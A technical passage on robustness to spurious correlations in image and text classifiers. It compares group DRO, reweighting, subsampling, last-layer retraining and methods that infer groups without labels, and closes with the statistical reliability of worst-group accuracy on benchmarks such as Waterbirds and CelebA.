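For example, suppose that the losses on the two points are 0 and 1 at $\theta_1$, 1 and 0 at $\theta_2$, and 0.6 each at $\theta^*$. The weighted loss at $\theta^*$ is 0.6 under any weights. With equal weights it is 0.5 at both $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and with unequal weights it is even lower at one of them, so no weighting selects $\theta^*$. If the losses were convex, the point midway between $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ would have a loss of at most 0.5 on both data points, and $\theta^*$ could not be the best compromise.

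Sagawa and colleagues tested for this problem in real networks by comparing group DRO with reweighting that samples every group equally often. Reweighting reached 88.0% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group and 83.3% on the worst CelebA group, which is 3.4 and 5.6 points below group DRO. The standard deviation of each score is between 1.1 and 2.8 points, so neither gap is much larger than sampling error could produce.

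Group DRO and reweighting differed most clearly on MultiNLI, a text dataset of sentence pairs. The classifier must decide whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither, and negation words such as "never" are more common in contradictions. Group DRO reached 77.7% accuracy on its worst group, while reweighting reached 64.8%, slightly less than ERM. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the spurious correlation is mild, because only about 7% of the training pairs contain one of the negation words, and that full balancing therefore does more harm than good. This is a conjecture about one dataset, but it fits the idea that group DRO can respond to a small problem with a small change in weights.

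### Subsampling against reweighting

Subsampling and reweighting give the same expected mix of groups, but they behave very differently when a network can fit all its training data.

Unlike reweighting, subsampling can move a maximum-margin boundary. Idrissi and colleagues explain that the boundary's position depends only on the support vectors, which are the examples closest to it, and that only subsampling can remove these examples.

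The logistic loss shows where the weight goes. Let $m$ be an example's distance from the boundary, on the correct side, and let $s$ be the overall size of the classifier's weights. Once the loss is small, it is roughly $e^{-sm}$. Multiplying it by a group weight $w$ gives

$$w\,e^{-sm} = e^{-s\left(m - \frac{\ln w}{s}\right)},$$

which is the loss of an unweighted example that lies closer to the boundary by $\ln w / s$. A weight of 20 moves the example by 0.6 if $s = 5$, but by only 0.03 if $s = 100$. Without regularisation, $s$ keeps growing as training continues, and the effect of the weight fades to nothing. A weight penalty or early stopping keeps $s$ small enough for the weight to matter.

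Idrissi and colleagues checked this on deep networks by restricting each method to runs with a weak weight penalty and no early stopping. This restriction lowered worst-group accuracy, averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA and two text benchmarks, by 12 points for reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO, but by 1.5 for subsampling. Group DRO behaves like reweighting because its changing group weights also affect training only through the loss.

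The maximum-margin argument describes where training would end up if it went on forever, but real training stops long before that. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that even a final layer trained alone approaches the maximum-margin solution extremely slowly. The argument therefore explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

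Early stopping makes reweighting more like subsampling. Idrissi and colleagues' best reweighted Waterbirds models stopped training after three passes' worth of images. With equal draws from the four groups, that is about 3,600 draws from each. Because some images are drawn repeatedly, the network would have trained on only about 64% of the 3,498 landbirds on land. But it would have trained on each waterbird on land about 64 times, so it could easily have memorised them.

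Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling first, because it trains faster and depends less on tuning. They also conclude that if subsampling to 56 images per group is enough to do well on Waterbirds, either the task is too easy or the methods that keep all the images are not learning much from them.

### What ordinary networks already know

Group DRO and balancing both change how the network is trained from the start. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, questioned whether this is necessary. An image classifier such as ResNet-50 has many layers that turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and a final linear layer that computes each class's score as a weighted sum of those features. A network could fail on waterbirds in bamboo because its features contain too little information about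 the bird, or because the final layer gives too much weight to the background.

To separate the two, Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with ERM on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird type and background. They then tested each network on the usual composite images and on the same birds on a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst group, usual test images | Worst group, birds on grey |
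|---|---:|---:|
| Half of each class on each background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% on the matching background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% on the matching background | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Networks that did badly on the usual images recognised the birds almost perfectly once the background was removed, even if their training data had no birds on the "wrong" background. A network's score for a composite image was also close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The network therefore still detects the bird when the background is misleading, but the background's score outweighs the bird's.

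Kirichenko and colleagues obtained similar results when they reversed the task and trained the network to predict the background. The network then relied on the bird as a shortcut, and its accuracy was 77.4% on the worst group of composites and 93.1% on backgrounds alone. Networks here evidently use whatever else predicts the class, whether that is the background or the bird.

These networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they may have been able to recognise birds before they were trained on Waterbirds. A test on coloured handwritten digits avoids this problem by using a small network with random initial weights. When 95% of the digits in each class had that class's colour, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 40.8%, and refitting the final layer on balanced data raised it to 91.6%. When 99.5% did, ERM's accuracy was 0% and refitting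 raised it to 80.4%. A network trained on digits whose colour was unrelated to their class reached 94.5%. The features learned by ERM therefore contained most of the relevant information, but they got worse as the correlation approached 100%.

A clearer failure occurred with images that paired a digit with a small photograph of a car or truck. When the digit predicted the class perfectly, Kirichenko and colleagues could not accurately identify the vehicle from the network's features. The vehicle (the core feature) was much harder to learn than the digit (the shortcut), and the digit alone was enough to classify every training example.

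### Last-layer retraining step by step

If the information is in the features, changing the final layer should be enough. Kirichenko and colleagues built deep feature reweighting (DFR) on this idea.

1. **Train the whole network with ERM** on the usual training set, without group labels or early stopping.
2. **Discard the final layer and freeze the rest.** Run the group-labelled validation images through the frozen network and save the features, 2,048 numbers per image for ResNet-50.
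3. **Balance the groups.** Keep every validation image in the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each of the others. This gives 532 images for Waterbirds and 728 for CelebA.
4. **Fit a new final layer** by logistic regression. Since there are more features than images, add an $\ell_1$ penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights and sets many of them to exactly zero.
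5. **Repeat the fit ten times** with different random samples and average the resulting weights.

The penalty strength is the only hyperparameter in the second stage. Kirichenko and colleagues chose it by fitting the layer on half of the validation data and measuring worst-group accuracy on the other half. They then refitted the layer on all of the validation data.

DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA. The worst-group scores are close to group DRO's 91.4% and 88.9%, even though DFR trains the network only once and needs no group labels for the training set.

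Group DRO uses the validation images only for tuning, whereas DFR also fits the final layer to them. This gives DFR an advantage on Waterbirds, because the artificially balanced validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land and the training set only 56. DFR has no such advantage on CelebA, which has 182 blond men for validation and 1,387 for training, but it does about as well as group DRO there too.

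Without the $\ell_1$ penalty, DFR's scores fell to 87.7% on Waterbirds and 86.0% on CelebA. A single fit on CelebA gave about 85%, and averaging three fits gave 88.6%. The quality of the first stage mattered less. A badly tuned ERM network with a worst-group accuracy of 24.1% on Waterbirds still reached 88.0% after refitting.

### Why the refitting data should be new

Kirichenko and colleagues also tried refitting the final layer on a balanced sample of the training set. CelebA's score fell from 88.3% to 80.7%, although the training set has far more blond men. They then left the blond men out of the first stage of training, and the score rose to 89.0%. A network produces different features for images it has already fitted than for new images from the same group, so a final layer fitted to the old images learns a rule that doesn't quite suit new ones.

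Leaving the minority groups out of the first stage made almost no difference on Waterbirds, where the score was 90.2% with them and 89.9% without. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) also concludes that the best worst-group accuracy requires held-out data.

Retraining the last layer on held-out images is not sufficient by itself. Hill and colleagues investigated earlier reports that it helped even when the held-out set was as unbalanced as the training set. They first suspected that neural collapse was the reason, but found none within the usual length of training on four benchmarks. Neural collapse would shrink the features of all training images in a class towards one point, dominated by the majority group. Held-out features would not collapse this way, so a layer fitted to them might be less biased.

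Hill and colleagues found no improvement over ERM when the held-out set had the same group proportions as the training set, but worst-group accuracy rose sharply when the groups were better balanced. They argue that some methods that seem to work without group labels balance the groups indirectly, for instance by balancing the classes or by giving more weight to images that the first network gets wrong.

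### Beyond the last layer

Retraining more of the network lowered scores in DFR's setting. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last residual block, a larger set of layers near the output, on the balanced validation images, CelebA's score fell from 88.3% to 83.0%. Retraining every layer from scratch gave 77.8% on CelebA and 35.6% on Waterbirds, which is understandable given that there were only a few hundred images to train on.

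The final layer's inputs can still limit the new classifier, because earlier layers may discard useful information. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) fit the classifier to features selected from all the layers and report significantly higher worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

Rudner and colleagues developed a method that can update the whole network without losing what it has learned. It adds a second loss to the ordinary training loss, computed on group-labelled validation images with extra weight on rare groups. Before computing this second loss, the method shifts the network's parameters slightly in the direction that increases the loss fastest. Training therefore favours parameters that still work after a small shift, which should help when the rare groups have few examples. Updating all layers gave 93.8% on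 Waterbirds and 90.2% on CelebA. When only the final layer was updated, removing the shift lowered the score from 90.2% to 83.2% on CelebA and from 93.2% to 92.7% on Waterbirds.

A newer method changes the features that the final layer trains on. HSFM, which Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *HSFM*, introduced, starts with a frozen ERM network and a small, class-balanced set of training images. For Waterbirds, it takes 16 images per class and computes their features $H$. It also selects the 64 validation images in each class with the highest loss, the "hard set". It then runs two nested loops:

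- **The inner loop** trains the final layer for a few gradient steps on the features $H$.
- **The outer loop** measures the resulting layer's loss on the hard set and works backwards through those steps to find how each feature should change: $H \leftarrow H - \eta \nabla_H L_{\text{hard}}$.

After several such edits, HSFM updates the final layer on the altered features, selects a new hard set and repeats the process. HSFM in effect creates the balanced examples that DFR needs to fit the final layer, by moving ordinary examples to where they correct the most errors. When Parast and colleagues used an image generator to visualise edited features, waterbirds on water turned into waterbirds on land, and blond women into blond men. HSFM needs group labels only for choosing hyperparameters, because high-loss images tend to come from the minority groups.

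HSFM reached 93.1% on the worst Waterbirds group and 89.2% on the worst CelebA group, compared with 92.3% and 88.3% for DFR in the same table. The gains are small, and the CelebA comparison is doubtful. Parast and colleagues trained on a reduced CelebA set with equal numbers of blond and non-blond people, but their DFR score is identical to the one Kirichenko and colleagues got with the full, unbalanced set.

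## How necessary are group labels?

HSFM trains without group labels but needs them to choose its hyperparameters, as do many other methods. Group labels have three uses: training the classifier, model selection (choosing hyperparameters and the stopping point), and scoring the finished classifier on the test set. Methods described as working without group labels often avoid them only in training. DFR fits its final layer to group-labelled validation images, so its validation set also serves as training data.

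Scoring always needs labels. Without them, nobody can compute worst-group accuracy or find out whether a remedy worked.

### Training without group labels

Methods that train without group labels have to guess which examples belong to the minority groups. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes a method, JTT, that bases this guess on a network's mistakes. JTT trains one network briefly with ERM, lists the training images that network gets wrong, and trains a second network with more weight on those images. Idrissi and colleagues repeated each listed image between 4 and 100 times.

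JTT assumes that the early network relies on the spurious attribute, so that its mistakes are mostly minority examples. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, derived how well this works. Suppose the attribute agrees with the class in a share $\rho$ of the training data, and the early network's prediction departs from the attribute with probability $\epsilon$. The minority's share of the mistakes is then

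$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

For Waterbirds, $\rho = 0.95$. With $\epsilon = 0.02$, minority images make up 72% of the mistakes, compared with 5% of the data. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, they make up only 17% of the mistakes, so JTT needs a first network that is badly biased.

JTT's assumption fails on a digit dataset that Garg and colleagues tested, where the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9 and the digit 8 is rare in training. Ordinary training (ERM) already classifies most of the 8s correctly, so its mistakes can't be used to identify them. JTT scored 92.2% on the worst group, below ERM's 93.9%.

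CelebA differs because most of the men and most of the women in it are not blond, so gender alone never makes "blond" the better guess. An early network that labelled everybody "not blond" would misclassify all 24,267 blond people in the training set, only 5.7% of whom are men. Giving those images more weight would mostly balance the classes. In experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, drawing equally from both classes gave 82.9% accuracy on CelebA's worst group, against 75.6% for JTT and 79.7% for ERM, although JTT's score varied by 7.7 points between runs.

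Learning from Failure (LfF), which *Learning from Failure* (2020) introduced, trains a biased and a debiased network at the same time. The biased network minimises a generalised cross-entropy loss,

$$L_{\text{GCE}} = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,q}}{q},$$

where $p_y$ is the probability it gives the correct class and $q$ is a hyperparameter, often 0.7. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary gradient multiplied by $p_y^{\,q}$. An image with $p_y = 0.9$ therefore keeps 93% of its influence on training, and one with $p_y = 0.1$ keeps 20%. As the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains, the biased network concentrates on examples it already finds easy.

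The debiased network weights each example by its relative difficulty, $L_B / (L_B + L_D)$, where $L_B$ and $L_D$ are the ordinary losses of the biased and debiased networks. If $L_B$ is 2.0 and $L_D$ is 0.5, the weight is 0.8. *Just Train Twice* avoids both the deliberate biasing and the alternating updates, which it describes as generally destabilising.

LfF relies on the assumption that whatever a network learns first and most easily is spurious. In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that methods built on this kind of assumption fail on coloured digits if the task is to name the colour instead of the digit, because colour is then the core feature and is still easy to learn. LfF can also do harm when there is little spurious correlation to remove. On CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset where attribute and class are almost unrelated, Yang and colleagues measured a worst-group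 accuracy of 13.7% for LfF and 41.7% for ERM.

Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL) looks for a way of splitting the training data that exposes a model's reliance on the attribute. It has two stages, which *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) sets out:

1. **Infer environments.** Take a fixed reference classifier $f$, usually one trained with ERM, and give each training example a probability of belonging to either of two environments. Adjust these probabilities so that the classifier violates an invariance condition as badly as possible.
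2. **Learn across environments.** Train a new classifier that has to work in both, for instance with an invariance penalty or group DRO.

A common version of the condition multiplies the classifier's scores by a number $w$ and measures how much the loss $R_e$ in environment $e$ would improve if $w$ moved away from 1:

$$\left\| \nabla_w R_e(w f)\big|_{w=1} \right\|^2.$$

Suppose $f$ relies on the background. Larger scores would then reduce the loss on images where the background matches the bird, and smaller scores would reduce it on the others. The penalty is therefore large when the two kinds of image are in separate environments, but the two effects can cancel when the images are mixed.

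EIIL depends on the reference classifier using the spurious feature. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) tested this on coloured digits with some labels deliberately made wrong. In the standard version, 25% of the labels are wrong, so colour predicts the label better than shape does, and EIIL does well. When fewer than 10% are wrong, shape is the better predictor, ERM performs well and EIIL fails. Presumably the inferred environments then differ in how well shape predicts the label, so the second stage suppresses shape instead of colour. On Waterbirds, however, EIIL worked even though ERM did not fail completely.

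GEORGE, the method introduced in *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), assumes that hidden groups form separate clusters in a network's features. It trains a network with ERM, clusters the features within each class, and runs group DRO with the clusters as groups. For each subclass on which ERM did badly, GEORGE found a cluster containing a large share of that subclass. The match was looser on ISIC, a set of skin-lesion photographs in which many benign lesions have a coloured patch beside them. The benign lesions without a patch often split into several clusters, partly because they consisted of two different kinds.

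GEORGE's clusters may not match the attribute used for scoring. In the comparison by Garg and colleagues, its worst-group accuracy on CelebA is 53.7%, compared with 40.3% for ERM and 89.3% for group DRO. Faces vary in many ways besides gender, and unsupervised clustering may group them by any of these.

### Choosing a model without group labels

All of these methods except GEORGE usually rely on group-labelled validation data for model selection. To measure how much that matters, Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 hyperparameter settings per method and dataset, and chose the setting and stopping point by either worst-group or average validation accuracy. The table gives worst-group test accuracy averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets.

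| Method | Group labels in training | Chosen by worst group | Points lost if chosen by average |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ERM | no | 73.5% | 15.6 |
| JTT | no | 74.1% | 19.7 |
| Class reweighting | no | 76.2% | 13.1 |
| Class subsampling | no | 69.6% | 24.4 |
| Group reweighting | yes | 78.4% | 17.2 |
| Group subsampling | yes | 78.8% | 10.4 |
| Group DRO | yes | 80.5% | 14.9 |

Group labels helped more in model selection than in training. The best method that trained on group labels beat the best one that didn't by 4.3 points. But when models were selected by average accuracy, no method that trained on group labels exceeded 68.4%, while plain ERM, which trains without them, reached 73.5% when selected by worst-group accuracy.

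Yang and colleagues tested other criteria that need no group labels and reached a more hopeful conclusion. For each training run, they compared the worst-group test accuracy at the stopping point each criterion would choose with the highest at any stopping point. Worst-class accuracy, the lower of the two class accuracies in a two-class task, did best overall.

| Criterion | CelebA | Waterbirds | Six main datasets | All twelve |
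|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Worst-class accuracy | −5.0 | −0.8 | −1.8 | −2.4 |
| Average of the class accuracies | −4.4 | −1.3 | −2.7 | −3.4 |
| Overall accuracy | −18.6 | −7.2 | −15.0 | −10.2 |

The six main datasets include CelebA but not Waterbirds. The 5.0-point loss on CelebA is an average with a standard deviation of 6.3, so some runs lost much more.

Choosing only a stopping point is easier than choosing hyperparameters as well, so these losses are not directly comparable with those of Idrissi and colleagues. But Yang and colleagues also compared complete hyperparameter searches with and without group labels in the validation data. Using worst-class accuracy when group labels were unavailable led to an average loss of less than two points there too.

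Average accuracy is a poor guide in both studies. They seem to conflict only because Idrissi and colleagues did not test worst-class accuracy, which can work when the smallest group belongs to the rarer class, as it does in Waterbirds and CelebA. The next table shows how each validation score would change if accuracy on the smallest group rose by 50 points and all else stayed the same.

| Validation set | Rise in overall accuracy | Rise in accuracy on the rarer class |
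|---|---:|---:|
| CelebA | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Waterbirds, as distributed | 5.5 | 25.0 |
| Waterbirds, with the training set's proportions | 0.6 | 2.5 |

On CelebA, even a very large improvement for blond men barely changes overall accuracy, and a slight loss on non-blond people can cancel that change. The same improvement changes accuracy on the blond class six times as much, but the signal is still weak because 94% of the blond validation images show women. Worst-class accuracy probably works there because errors on blond men and blond women have a common cause. A network that predicts "blond" too rarely misses both groups, and a stopping point that corrects this helps both.

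Class accuracy is a poor guide to a rare group's accuracy when the group fails for a reason that the rest of its class does not share. One of the twelve datasets combines chest X-rays from two hospitals, and 90% of the pneumonia cases come from one of them. The smallest group, pneumonia cases from the other hospital, belongs to the rarer class. Even so, choosing models by worst-class accuracy lost 6.9 points, nearly as much as the 8.2 points lost by choosing on overall accuracy.

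### What Waterbirds' validation set gives away

The Waterbirds validation set is balanced by background, so it carries information about the groups even if nobody uses the group labels. Worst-class accuracy benefits from this, because accuracy on waterbirds is then the average of their accuracy on land and water backgrounds.

The effect is larger for methods that also train on the validation images. Yang and colleagues report 89.0% for DFR on Waterbirds when attributes are unknown in both the training and validation data, and no more than 77.5% for any other method. In this setting, methods that normally balance groups balance classes instead.

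Their appendix describes DFR as refitting the last layer on a balanced validation set with group annotations. A run without attributes cannot have used those annotations, but it may well have used the same images with only the classes balanced. If so, balancing the classes also roughly balanced the groups. The Waterbirds validation set has 266 waterbirds, and drawing 266 landbirds to match gives 532 images, with about 133 in each group. This is the same size and mix as the set that Kirichenko and colleagues built using group labels.

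The other scores fit this explanation. Classifier retraining (CRT) also freezes the features and refits the final layer with balanced classes, but it uses no special validation set. DFR beat it by 12.7 points on Waterbirds but by only 4.1 on CelebA, where men make up 6% of the blond validation images. Without attributes, DFR scored 73.7% on CelebA, compared with the 88.3% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached with group labels. These scores cannot prove which images the run used, because held-out data may help for other reasons. Still, the 89.0% is weak evidence that DFR works without group labels on ordinary, unbalanced data.

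In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the value of validation images by keeping a network's features fixed and fitting only the final layer, on either training or validation images. Both sets had group labels, and every group counted equally. Using validation images instead of training images raised worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 92.5% on Waterbirds, but only from 87.6% to 89.4% on CelebA. The larger gain on Waterbirds fits the advantage that its balanced validation set gives DFR. However, the gap depends on how the final layer is refit, since Kirichenko and colleagues reached 90.2% on Waterbirds with training images.

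The same question arises for the method of Li and colleagues, which uses no group labels and reaches 91.1% on Waterbirds and 84.3% on CelebA. It works on the features of a network trained with ERM:

1. **Guess the groups.** Compute the average feature vector of each class. Treat an example that lies closer to another class's average as a minority example.
2. **Estimate an unbiased average** for each class by giving the guessed majority and minority equal weight.
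3. **Rescale the features** so that examples move towards their class's unbiased average, which shrinks features that differ between the groups.
4. **Train a new final layer** on equal samples from the two guessed groups.

Li and colleagues learn the rescaling from validation images. On Waterbirds, an ordinary class average over those images already gives both backgrounds equal weight, which is what the second step is meant to estimate. But balance alone does not seem to explain the result, because worst-group accuracy fell to 74.0% when they replaced the guessed groups with random examples. Testing the method on a Waterbirds validation set with the training set's proportions would settle how much the balance contributes, but they did not do this.

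### Fewer labels, or none

Group labels on a small set of examples can replace group labels on all the training data. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) describes Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA), which uses a small number of group labels to train a first model to predict groups, then runs group DRO on the predicted groups. SSA's scores of 89.0% on Waterbirds and 89.8% on CelebA are close to those of group DRO with true labels.

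Class labels further reduce the number of group labels needed. To build a balanced validation sample from CelebA, someone would have to record the gender of all 3,056 blond people to find the 182 men, and of about 400 others to get equally large groups of non-blond men and women. That is roughly 3,450 labels, compared with 162,770 for the whole training set. But labels collected with little effort may contain mistakes. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* found that methods relying on group labels can perform worse than one that infers the groups itself when only 5% of the training data has wrong group labels.

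Garg and colleagues use no group labels in training or model selection. Their neural classification tree trains a network for one pass over Waterbirds or CelebA, then divides each class into an "easy" branch of images the network classified correctly and a "hard" branch of images it misclassified. Each branch gets its own output, and the network learns to predict the branch as well as the class. The method can then split every branch again. On test images, the hard branches contained 74% of waterbirds on land and 73% of blond men.

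To select a model, they group the validation images by the branch that the network predicts and use the lowest accuracy among the groups. During training, the rank correlation between this measure and true worst-group accuracy was 0.87 on Waterbirds and 0.92 on CelebA, but only 0.43 on the digit dataset where JTT failed. Both methods use early mistakes to identify the minority, so they have trouble with the same data.

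The tree reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA. The CelebA result is more convincing because CelebA's validation set is as skewed as its training set. XRM, another method that needs no group labels, trains two networks on separate halves of the data and infers groups from their confident mistakes on each other's half. Combined with group DRO, it reached 88.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA.

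ProME appeared in the same year as the tree but uses group labels more heavily. It splits the training images at the median of a margin, which measures how much closer an image's features are to its own class's average than to the other class's. It then trains the network to do equally well on both halves. Finally, it takes several saved versions of the network, fits a new final layer to each using group-labelled validation images, and keeps the version with the highest worst-group accuracy.

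Most of the performance seems to come from the refit. Wang and colleagues compared four variants of the first stage on Waterbirds, and their scores differed by 12.2 points before the refit and by 1.25 points after it. Removing the pressure to do equally well on both halves made no clear difference to the final score, which was 90.7% without it and 90.3% with it. ProME's best results exceed those of plain DFR by only 0.2 points on Waterbirds and 1.0 on CelebA.

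The table sorts the methods by their use of group labels before final scoring. The figures come from the papers that introduced the methods or from the comparisons by Wang and colleagues and Garg and colleagues, so small differences may reflect different set-ups.

| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ERM | none | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| GEORGE | none | 76.2% | 53.7% |
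| Neural classification tree | none | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| XRM with group DRO | none | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| Li and colleagues' method | none | 91.1% | 84.3% |
| JTT | selection | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| EIIL | selection | 78.7% | 83.3% |
| SSA | fitting and selection | 89.0% | 89.8% |
| DFR | fitting and selection | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ProME | fitting and selection | 93.1% | 89.3% |
| Group DRO | training and selection | 91.4% | 88.9% |

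EIIL's entry in the table is uncertain because Wang and colleagues report those figures, while Garg and colleagues report 87.3% for Waterbirds and 81.3% for CelebA. Papers also disagree about which methods need group labels. Li and colleagues mark JTT as using no group labels for validation, although its scores of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA come from models chosen with group-labelled validation data.

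### Why images and classes are not enough

The best methods that don't use group labels now score almost as well as those with full group labels, at least on benchmarks whose spurious attribute is already well known. No method can match them on every dataset without group labels or other extra information. *ZIN* (2022) studies what a learner needs, beyond inputs and classes, to identify the features whose link to the class stays the same when conditions change.

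Suppose that every image contains two cues, and each agrees with the class in 90% of the training images, independently of the other. The first cue could be the core feature and the second spurious, or the reverse. Both cases produce the same training data, so an algorithm that receives only images and classes must return the same classifier in both. If that classifier relies on the first cue alone, it will work in the first case and fail in the second. Collecting more images does not help, because the two cases would still produce the same data.

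Methods that don't use group labels instead assume which cue is spurious. LfF assumes it is the cue that a network learns most easily, and EIIL assumes it is the cue that the reference classifier uses. On the coloured digits, changing only the share of wrong class labels made EIIL's assumption fail.

*ZIN* replaces the assumption with extra information about each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. It learns to use this information to divide the examples into several environments. It also trains a separate classifier for each environment on the shared features. If a separate classifier does better in its environment than the common one, the relationship between the features and the class varies between environments. *ZIN* searches for the division that maximizes this advantage, while training the features to keep it small.

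The extra information can help without naming the spurious attribute, but only if it is related to changes in the attribute's correlation with the label. Dividing bird photographs by location could show that the background is unreliable if the proportion of waterbirds that appear on land varies widely between locations, but not if it is the same everywhere.

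## How reliable is worst-group accuracy as a measure?

HSFM beats DFR by 0.9 points on CelebA's worst group, and many other gaps between methods are about as small. That group, blond men, has 180 test images, so 0.9 points is fewer than two images. Whether such a gap is meaningful depends on how much the scores would change with a different set of test images.

### The error from a small test group

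Suppose that the $n$ test images in a group are random draws from all images of that kind, and that the classifier's true accuracy on them is $p$. Each image then counts as 1 (right) with probability $p$ and 0 (wrong) otherwise, which gives it a variance of $p(1-p)$. The variances of independent draws add up, so the number of correct images has variance $np(1-p)$. Dividing that number by $n$ to get the measured accuracy divides the variance by $n^2$, which leaves a standard error of

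$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The table applies this to the best group DRO scores on the two benchmarks, and to validation groups with the same accuracy.

| Group | Images | Accuracy | Standard error | Value of one image |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CelebA test, blond men | 180 | 88.9% | 2.3 points | 0.56 points |
| CelebA validation, blond men | 182 | 88.9% | 2.3 points | 0.55 points |
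| Waterbirds test, waterbirds on land | 642 | 91.4% | 1.1 points | 0.16 points |
| Waterbirds validation, waterbirds on land | 133 | 91.4% | 2.4 points | 0.75 points |

Sagawa and colleagues report the same test-set standard errors beside their scores. The CelebA score plus or minus two standard errors runs from about 84% to 94%. If two methods scoring near 89% were each tested on a separate sample, each sample would need about 7,900 blond men for a one-point gap to equal two standard errors. CelebA has 1,749 across its training, validation and test sets. The formula also assumes that the labels are right, and more images would not remove the effect of systematic label errors.

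Researchers use the validation groups to select models, but on Waterbirds the validation score has more than twice the standard error of the test score. Suppose that 50 hyperparameter settings all had a true accuracy of 91.4% and that their validation errors were independent. The best of the 50 validation scores would then be about 5.5 points too high on average, and the choice between settings would be random. Real models tend to fail on the same images, which makes the effect smaller. An unbalanced validation set would contain only about 13 waterbirds on land, which would raise the standard error to 7.8 points.

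### What random seeds leave out

Papers usually report the spread over random seeds instead of this sampling error. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the images. Yang and colleagues ran each method with three seeds and report a worst-group accuracy of 69.6 ± 0.2 for class reweighting on CelebA. The sampling standard error at that accuracy is 3.4 points for a group of 180 blond men.

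All seeds are evaluated on the same test images. If these 180 men are easier to classify than blond men in general, all three runs score higher, so the spread between them stays small and more seeds would not correct the error. The 3.4 points are an upper limit for an average over seeds, since errors that differ between runs partly cancel. The spread over seeds still measures how much a method's result changes when it is retrained.

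### Comparing two models on the same images

Sharing a test set can make a comparison between two models more precise. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, a toolbox for analysing performance on subgroups, note that the samples in such a comparison are paired, which calls for different statistics. Images that both models get right, or both get wrong, do not contribute to the difference. Let $b$ be the number of images that only model A gets right and $c$ the number that only model B gets right. The difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

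$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose model A classifies 160 of the 180 blond men correctly and model B classifies 153. Treating the two scores as independent gives a difference of 3.9 points with a standard error of 3.5. In a paired comparison, the standard error depends on how often the models disagree.

| | Few disagreements | Many disagreements |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only A is right | 8 | 20 |
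| Only B is right | 1 | 13 |
| Difference in accuracy | 3.9 points | 3.9 points |
| Standard error of the difference | 1.6 points | 3.2 points |
| p-value | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The p-value comes from the exact version of McNemar's test. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour A as B. A split at least as uneven as 8 to 1 would then occur 4% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 20 to 13 would occur 30% of the time. The accuracies are identical in the two cases, so a published table of scores is not enough to run the test, which requires each model's prediction for each image.

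Two models compared on worst-group accuracy may have different worst groups, which complicates the comparison. One solution is to resample the test images within each group many times, compute each model's worst-group accuracy on every resample, and look at the spread of the difference between the two.

### The minimum falls as groups multiply

The standard error describes a group chosen in advance, but worst-group accuracy is the lowest of several noisy scores. Write $\hat{a}_g$ for the measured accuracy of group $g$ and $a_g$ for its true accuracy. The lowest measured score can never exceed any single group's score, so the same holds for their expected values:

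$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_g \hat{a}_g\right] \le \min_g a_g.$$

Worst-group accuracy is therefore biased downwards, and the bias grows with the number of groups. The table shows the expected worst-group accuracy when every group has a true accuracy of 90% and 100 independent test images.

| Number of groups | Expected worst-group accuracy |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 90.0% |
| 4 | 86.9% |
| 16 | 84.4% |
| 64 | 82.4% |
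| 144 | 81.4% |

For 64 groups, the normal approximation gives a worst-group accuracy of 83.0%. Either way, a classifier that is equally accurate on all groups appears to do about seven points worse on one of them.

The bias is small when one group is clearly worse than the others, as blond men are in CelebA under ordinary training, because that group nearly always has the lowest score. It is largest when the groups are equally accurate, which is what group DRO aims for. If all four Waterbirds groups had a true accuracy of 91%, the measured minimum would be about one point too low, so the score slightly understates the success of methods that even out accuracy across groups.

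Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, studied datasets with many more groups. They took 12 image collections, such as birds, aircraft and textures, each with 20 classes, and redrew every picture in 20 styles, including clouds, autumn leaves and fauvist painting. Each combination of class and style is a group, so every dataset has 400 groups.

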